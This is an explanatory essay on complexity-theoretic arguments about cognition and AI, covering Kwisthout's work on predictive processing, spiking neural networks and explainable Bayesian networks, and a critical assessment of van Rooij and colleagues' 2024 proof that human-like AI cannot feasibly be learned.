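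Approximation does not remove the problem, for the reasons Kwisthout and colleagues gave in 2011. Most working models of predictive processing are fast because they make simplifying assumptions, such as that the distributions are bell curves or that the variables are independent. According to Kwisthout and van Rooij, these assumptions remove the structured relations that higher cognition needs. Someone who applies the theory only to perception and movement can accept this and keep the fast models, but Clark wanted the theory to cover thought and social understanding as well. Kwisthout and van Rooij also write that such methods would be arbitrarily far off for most inputs. NP-hardness alone doesn't support that claim, because it concerns the worst inputs.

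Prediction is tractable when the number of prediction variables and the treewidth are both small. It takes on the order of c^|Pred| · c^t · n steps, where c is the number of values per variable, |Pred| the number of prediction variables, t the treewidth and n the size of the network. With yes/no variables, eight prediction variables and a treewidth of 5, that is 8,192 · n steps, which is manageable even for thousands of variables. With a treewidth of 40, it is about 280 trillion · n. If the brain needs only the single best prediction, the number of prediction variables can be large as long as that prediction is highly probable and the treewidth is low.

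Neuroscientists would therefore have to find out whether the brain's causal models have these properties, and Kwisthout and van Rooij admit that nobody yet knows how to measure them. As a rule of thumb, they count parameter values of about 2 to 10 as small. Networks of spiking neurons can approximate Bayesian inference, and in one well-known design the number of neurons grows in proportion to c^t. For yes/no variables (c = 2) and a treewidth (t) of 40, c^t is about a trillion, while a human brain has fewer than a hundred billion neurons. A brain built on that design would need models of lower treewidth, but the design relies on biologically implausible assumptions, so the comparison doesn't measure real brains.

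*The Bayesian Brain and Predictive Processing* (2026), an essay on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, concludes from these proofs that the tractability claim is "fundamentally mistaken". The 2020 results are more limited. Kwisthout and van Rooij think it quite plausible that the brain performs tractable Bayesian inference, possibly by predictive processing. They deny only that prediction itself makes the inference tractable.

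### Learning a new concept

Their analysis treated revising a model as adjusting probabilities in an existing network, which they recognised was too simple. Someone who discovers that young people greet each other with fist bumps must add a new action to their model, and perhaps a new variable for age. In *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* (2022), Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues, including Kwisthout and van Rooij, argue that predictive processing has no good account of such changes.

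They criticize a proposal called model expansion, in which a learner starts with a fixed number of blank hypotheses, or spare slots. When an observation fits a blank slot at least as well as any concept already in use, the learner starts using that slot for the observation. This looks like acquiring a concept, but the total number of slots never changes.

Rutar and colleagues prove that if the world has more categories than such a learner has slots, the learner must eventually fail in one of two ways. In the first, which they call cognitive blindness, some category has no slot that consistently represents it. For example, someone with concepts only for flamingos, geese and swans would classify an ostrich as one or another of these, depending on the distance and the light. In the second, category conflation, every category has such a slot, but at least two categories share one, as when a child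 thinks that ducks and geese are a single kind of bird, the "guck".

The proof is just the pigeonhole principle, and at any one moment it applies to people too, since a brain has only so many concepts. The argument depends on people being able to notice the problem and add a new concept, which a learner that has used up its slots cannot do. A defender could assume more slots than anyone fills in a lifetime. Rutar and colleagues answer that new categories, such as bitcoin, keep appearing, but the contents of blank slots don't have to be specified in advance, so the learner only needs enough slots.

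Their alternative is to let the model itself change by adding, removing, merging or splitting variables. For example, children add a variable when they learn that bacteria exist and remove one when they stop believing in Santa Claus. They only tentatively suggest conditions that might trigger each change, so it is still unclear how a brain would choose among the many possible changes in a reasonable time.

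### Counting spikes

*The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) argues that even approximate Bayesian inference would need more energy than the brain has available. The brain has about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. However, neither the brain's total consumption nor ordinary complexity theory, which counts only time and memory, shows how much energy a given inference needs.

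The omission also matters for computer hardware. A conventional computer keeps its processor and memory apart and uses a lot of energy moving data between them. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi, combine the two in a network of artificial neurons that communicate by brief pulses called spikes. Two networks of 1,000 neurons might each run for 100 time steps, with one producing 500 spikes in total and the other nearly 100,000. Both take the same time and space, but the second probably uses far more energy.

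Kwisthout and Donselaar (2020), in *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks*, therefore measure three resources: time steps, neurons and spikes. In their model, each neuron k has an electrical potential

u_k(t) = m_k · u_k(t−1) + Σ_j w_jk · x_j(t−d_jk).

Here m_k is the fraction of the old potential that remains after one step, and x_j is 1 when neuron j spikes and 0 otherwise. The connection from j to k has a weight w_jk and a delay d_jk. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets. One neuron signals "yes" and another "no".

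A conventional computer first reads the input and builds a network for it, so the network contains both the problem and the method of solving it. Without a limit on this preparation, the computer could solve the problem itself and then build a single neuron that fires for "yes". Kwisthout and Donselaar therefore define classes S(R_T, R_S), where R_T limits the computer's time and memory, and R_S limits the network's time, size and number of spikes. A yes/no problem belongs to the class if, for every input, the computer can build a network within R_T that gives the correct answer within R_S.

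They prove that when both parts run in polynomial time, the combination solves exactly the problems in P, because a conventional computer can simulate the network one neuron and one time step at a time. Spiking chips could save a great deal of energy, but they would not make an NP-hard problem tractable unless P equals NP. If the model captures what matters about real neurons, the same limit applies to brains.

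### A test on a chip

Ali and Kwisthout (2019), in *A Spiking Neural Algorithm for the Network Flow Problem*, applied the approach to finding how much water a network of pipes can carry from a source to a sink. The standard method finds a route with spare capacity, sends as much water along it as its narrowest pipe allows, and repeats until no such route is left. The problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest in P. Theorists expect such problems to gain little from parallel processing, so this one is poorly suited to a chip whose neurons work in parallel.

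Their solution divides the work between the chip and a conventional computer that can use it repeatedly. The chip has neurons for every pipe. A wave of spikes starts at the sink and spreads backwards, skipping pipes that are full. If it reaches the source, a second set of neurons sends it forward again, and the order in which they fire gives the route. The computer reads off the route, updates the flow and starts another search. By Ali and Kwisthout's analysis, the computer needs only a small, fixed amount of working memory, while the time, neurons and spikes the chip needs for each search grow in proportion to the number of pipes.

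The standard method can also send water "back" along a pipe to undo an earlier choice that turned out badly, but the spiking algorithm, as printed, has no neurons for this. On some networks it would stop below the maximum, although its answers matched the standard method's in all the simulated tests. The paper's abstract also calls the problem intractable when the computer may consult the chip only once, but the hardness proof concerns a more general problem, with minimum flows and extra reservoirs.

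In the hardware test, only the search for routes ran on Loihi. On random networks with up to 100 junctions, energy use and running time both grew roughly in line with the number of pipes. This was predicted for energy, but the simulations had suggested much slower, logarithmic growth in running time. Ali and Kwisthout did not measure the energy used by the same search on a conventional processor, but inferred the energy saving from Loihi's generally low consumption.

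The theory had large gaps in 2020. Kwisthout and Donselaar had not shown that allowing a network more spikes ever lets it solve more problems, as allowing an ordinary computer more time does. They also had no way to spread the resources used to build a network over its many uses, which is needed to analyse a network that learns. Kwisthout and co-authors have since published an energy benchmark for physics applications (2023) and an improved spiking algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network (2024), according to Radboud University. The project on the theory's foundations runs until 2028.

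According to Radboud University, a newer project, also planned to run until 2028, concerns bits stored in tiny magnetic structures. These bits can change very fast and use very little energy, but they disturb their neighbours, which makes their values correlated. Sampling algorithms need random bits, so Kwisthout and his collaborators are trying to design algorithms that can use these correlated ones.

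### AI as an aid to judgment

Energy was also a theme of Kwisthout's inaugural lecture as professor. According to Radboud University's summary, *Sustainable AI for decision support*, he argued that people should evaluate AI against the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, considering its energy consumption, its treatment of private data and the working conditions behind it. He criticised the ecological footprint of generative AI and said that developers should serve society's needs instead of advancing technology for its own sake, and that AI should support human judgment, not replace it. The summary doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or the 2024 proof about learning human-like AI. These views don't depend on an intractability theorem, since someone who expects human-like AI soon could share them.

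The lecture's main example was medicine. Kwisthout leads a Dutch research programme on personalised cancer care that began in 2023 and has fourteen doctoral and postdoctoral positions. It aims to build systems that help patients and doctors decide together, taking into account the quality of life the patient hopes for during and after treatment. According to Radboud University, existing systems explain their advice badly, don't adapt over time and fit poorly into clinical routines.

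Kwisthout prefers Bayesian networks for this work because people can inspect their variables and probabilities, unlike those of most deep learning systems. But the advice a network gives can still be hard to understand. Kwisthout (2022) points out in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* that summing over the unobserved variables in a MAP computation hides which of them mattered. He calls an explanation MAP-independent of an unobserved variable if it would stay the same whatever value that variable had.

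His numbers could describe a tumour that may have returned. A blood test, not yet done, has a 0.6 probability of being positive. The probability that the tumour has returned is 0.6 if the test is positive and 0.3 if it is negative, so at present it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48. The system therefore reports that the tumour has probably not returned, but a positive test, the more likely result, would reverse that conclusion. A doctor would want to know this before deciding whether to order the test.

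Checking each missing test separately isn't always enough. In Kwisthout's second example, a positive result on one test alone would give a probability of 0.42, and on another alone, 0.44. Neither result would change the conclusion by itself, but if both were positive, the probability would be 0.6 and the conclusion would reverse.

To rule out such combinations, the obvious algorithm recomputes the MAP explanation for every possible set of results. Ten yes/no tests require up to 1,024 computations, and thirty require up to about a billion. Kwisthout proves that a yes/no version of the problem is about as hard as MAP (it is complete for co-NP^PP, the complementary class to MAP's). The problem becomes tractable if there are few tests to consider, few variables to explain and few values per variable, and the network also has either low treewidth or few other unobserved variables.

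## The 2024 proof that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned, and the replies to it

Kwisthout's theorems concern how hard it is to carry out a given computation, such as finding the best explanation for a patient's symptoms. A separate question is how hard it is to find the right program. A program may run quickly and still be practically impossible to discover, just as a safe's combination takes seconds to enter but perhaps years to guess.

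In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi and colleagues claim to prove that training on human data cannot feasibly produce a system that behaves like a person, even under ideal conditions. The paper, which Kwisthout did not co-write, cites three of his articles (the 2011 letter on approximation, its 2013 sequel and the 2020 analysis of predictive brains) as examples of how to test theories of cognition with complexity theory, and the 2019 textbook as a guide to the method. The proof relies on a theorem about learning programs that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022, not on any of these works.

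### An engineer with every advantage

The proof begins with a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI that behaves like a human. Ingenia can draw samples, free of error and bias, from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behavior b that a person might show in it. Ingenia can use any machine learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

The proof represents each situation as a string of n bits, where n must be large enough to encode everything that might affect what a person does. In a 2024 press release carried by ScienceBlog, van Rooij gives the example of a conversation in which a remark from fifteen minutes or half a lifetime ago may suddenly matter. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a human might show in situation s.

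The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given a size limit K and a way of sampling from D, find a program A no longer than K that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where the situations s come from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The functions δ and ε can be small, but not negligible, which means that each must be at least 1/n^d for some constant d once n is large.

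This is a very low bar. Suppose every situation allows four behaviours, of which only one is human, so guessing is right 25% of the time. If n is 100 and both functions equal 1/n, Ingenia's program has to be right only 26% of the time, and Ingenia has to find such a program in only one out of a hundred attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human behaviour comes from some computation, so a program that behaves like a human exists, and they allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time. Their result would therefore hold even if the tractable cognition thesis is true and everything the mind computes is tractable, because the difficulty would lie entirely in finding the program.

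### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program no longer than k, however slow, is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

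The extra term in the chance case shrinks very fast. With c = 1/2, it is about 0.001 when n is 100 and about 10⁻³⁰ when n is 10,000.

The problem is to decide which case holds. Although the cases are far apart, a perfectly predictable bit can look like a coin toss to anyone who doesn't know the rule behind it, which is what good ciphers depend on. Trying every program up to length k would take exponentially long, and Hirahara's theorem implies that the problem is NP-hard.

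If Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, one could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour in that situation, with K set to k. Since y is a single bit, a random guess is right half the time.

In the perfect case, a suitable program exists, so each run of Ingenia's method has at least a small probability of returning a program that beats guessing. If that probability is 1%, the chance that 300 runs all fail is less than 5%. One then uses fresh samples to test every program the method returned. It takes tens of thousands of samples to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50.1% of the time, but the number grows only polynomially with n. If the best program clearly beats guessing, the answer is "perfect". In the chance case, no program within the size limit can pass the test except by luck,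 so the answer is "chance".

Every step takes polynomial time if Ingenia's method does. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem, and so for every problem in NP. This is the Ingenia theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that no tractable method for Ingenia's problem "exists or can exist" is true only if randomised algorithms cannot efficiently solve every problem in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists believe they cannot, but nobody has proved it.

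The proof depends on the size limit. In the chance case, a program longer than k might still predict y well, so a method that returned such programs could pass the test in both cases. As set out, the proof doesn't exclude a fast method that finds a human-like program much longer than the shortest one, and such a method would be useful where memory is plentiful.

### Whose behaviour?

The reduction does not depend on any fact about people. This is the central point of a critique by Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy points out that the appendix requires Ingenia's method to work "regardless of the distribution". A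 method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the distributions that encode hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case it would not contradict Hirahara's theorem.

The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every efficiently sampled distribution. As Guerzhoy notes, theorists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. Applying the result to human-like AI would require showing that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. He compares this with satisfiability, which is NP-hard in general but easy when each condition in the formula involves only two variables.

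Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij had made much the same distinction in 2011, when they told modellers to look for the property that made their inputs easy. By that reasoning, the success of machine learning on human data is a reason to ask what makes the data learnable.

Guerzhoy also argues by reductio ad absurdum. If the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, replace human behaviour in the proof, the mathematics stays the same, and it seems to follow that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. A defender could object that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while complexity theory is about what happens as inputs grow. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. The task is to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is easy for images of any size, yet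 the same reasoning would make it intractable.

Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues attach importance to the distribution D not being completely arbitrary, since a computer has to be able to sample from it efficiently. This condition excludes too little, because a distribution in which people answer every question with ungrammatical strings also meets it.

### Could human behaviour itself be hard to learn?

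One way to repair the proof would be to find hard problems in human behaviour. People can follow many algorithms with pen and paper, including some whose results are very hard to predict. For example, if someone encrypts messages with a secret key, no learner can predict the output without the key.

Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. If the data leave out the key, the learning problem is impossible but also unnatural. If the data include the steps the person worked through, the problem may become easy. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use algorithms that already exist as computer code, which a learner could find in its training data.

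This repair faces a further difficulty because the definition requires a program to beat guessing only slightly, and only on average. A few unlearnable activities therefore can't make human behaviour as a whole unlearnable. In the example with four behaviours, a program that handled 1% of situations perfectly and guessed in the rest would be right 25.75% of the time. That is enough, provided the 1% doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. For human behaviour to be intractable in the theorem's sense, almost everything people do would have to look random to every fast learner, including whether they return a greeting. The low bar makes the theorem about arbitrary distributions stronger, but it makes the claim about people much harder to believe.

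Guerzhoy's other main point is that some learning method might have inductive biases that suit human behaviour. Inductive biases are built-in preferences that make a method generalise well on some kinds of data and badly on others. No method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but a good one exists for any particular computable function. Convolutional neural networks, for example, do well on photographs because their structure suits natural images.

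This isn't an error in the proof, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, because a theorem about all distributions doesn't have to mention biases. But it is an obstacle to proving a theorem about the human distribution. Children learn to behave like people within a few years, which suggests that a suitable bias exists. A defender could reply, much as Rich and colleagues argued about mental shortcuts in 2020, that evolution needed an enormous search to find this bias and that engineers can't repeat the search. That may be right, and Guerzhoy himself allows that nobody may ever find good biases for training AGI, but it would need an argument separate from the Ingenia theorem.

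So the objection about the distribution succeeds. The theorem still holds for learning in general, but it doesn't show that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned. The objection also undermines van Rooij and colleagues' claim to have derived a "reliable lower-bound" on the difficulty of the real project. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every efficiently sampled distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

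### From the theorem to forecasts

Van Rooij and colleagues draw several practical conclusions, and some of them would not follow even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour.

They argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a tractable procedure that is guaranteed to find it, and that no such procedure can exist. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But the lack of a guarantee is weak evidence about how likely AGI is. Drug companies have found many antibiotics without a procedure that was certain to find one.

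They also write that any system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. An NP-hardness result can't support a timeframe, because it concerns how the computation required grows as n increases without limit and doesn't give the value of n at which the problem becomes infeasible. The press release makes an even stronger claim, that there is "no conceivable method of achieving what big tech companies promise".

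Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that performance cannot scale up, and that AI systems will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve. A system can be wrong in that many situations and still be right nearly all the time. If situations are 60 bits long and equally likely, a program that is right in 99% of them is still wrong in about 10¹⁶. Van Rooij and colleagues then make the stronger claim that the AI systems people actually produce fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. This is very hard to accept for written language. Almost every possible string of a hundred letters is gibberish, so a program that usually replies with a sensible sentence does far better than guessing.

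The phrase "human(-like or -level)", used throughout the paper, combines two different goals. The formal definition measures only whether a program does what a human might do. A chess program that beats every grandmaster could fail by that measure, because its best moves may be ones no human would play. An engineer who wants a machine that can do people's work doesn't have to solve AI-by-Learning. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay about intractability arguments in general, mentions this possibility of avoiding a hard problem entirely.

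Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, arguing that each is already open-ended. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece. If engineers could tractably make the parts and combine them, they could tractably make the whole, which contradicts the theorem. This argument is valid, but it assumes that making the whole is intractable, so it has the same gap.

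### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI's effect on psychology. They call present systems "decoys", which look like minds and mislead scientists who study them as minds. They cite tests in which language models and vision models behave differently from people, and they expect the cycle of impressive claims and later debunking to continue. These tests are evidence that present systems differ from people, whether or not the theorem applies. Their reply to anyone who finds an AI very human-like is less helpful. They say the testing wasn't critical enough, which means that no test an AI passes could count against their view.

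Their best argument for caution doesn't depend on complexity. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 preprint, van Rooij and Guest point out that people could predict the tides long before they could explain them. An accurate tide table contains nothing about the moon's gravity. Similarly, a program could predict what people do without showing how they do it. Even a match between the program's internal states and brain recordings wouldn't prove that the program works as the brain does, since the parts of a digital clock correlate with those of an analogue one although the two work differently.

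*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) is more favorable to AI models, arguing that they provide quantitative theories of cognition that researchers badly need and can test against data, even though the models can't learn as humans do. The two positions are closer than they sound. Even a tide table makes testable predictions, and the dispute is over how much a successful prediction reveals about the mechanism.

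The 2025 preprint also restates the Ingenia theorem as an established result about AI, and it doesn't cite Guerzhoy. Van Rooij and Guest softened several sentences before the article appeared in a psychology journal in 2026:

| Subject | 2025 preprint | 2026 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating human behaviour | AI systems cannot possibly do it in any reliable way | they cannot realistically do it in a reliable way across all domains |
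| Tractable accounts of general mental capacities | machine learning will not provide them | there is no good reason to expect machine learning to provide them |
| People who call their AI system a theory of cognition | they are overstating what it can do | they are probably overstating what it can do |

Both versions keep the prediction that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The news item *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, which Radboud University published when the journal article came out, is categorical again and quotes the claim that AI-based research "will never be an adequate substitute" for understanding human thought. The revised wording is easier to defend as an opinion about current systems, but it doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection that the theorem doesn't concern human behaviour in particular.

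### What AI systems have done since

In a footnote to the preprint, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". In their view, the theorem excludes doing so in general. A model that accurately predicted people's choices in a fixed set of laboratory experiments would therefore not refute them, though it would show that at least some human behaviour is learnable at the sizes psychologists study.

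Mazeika and colleagues introduced a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and later agents have done better.

This doesn't refute the Ingenia theorem. The index measures the quality of the finished work, so an agent can succeed by methods that no human freelancer would use. The projects are also a finite collection, while the theorem is about all efficiently sampled distributions as n grows, so no score on this or any other benchmark could contradict it.

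The improvement counts against the forecasts. If intractability kept AI systems from handling varied, realistic work, we would expect progress to stall as the projects became more complicated than textbook exercises. Someone could still argue that the truly open-ended work lies in the projects that agents fail, and that progress will stop there, but the theorem gives no reason to put the limit there or anywhere else.

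A closer test of the claim about human-likeness would compare AI systems with people in increasingly long and varied situations, such as conversations that depend on remarks made minutes, then months, then years earlier. If van Rooij and colleagues are right about what happens in practice, the systems should get worse at predicting what people do as the relevant history grows, until they do little better than guessing.
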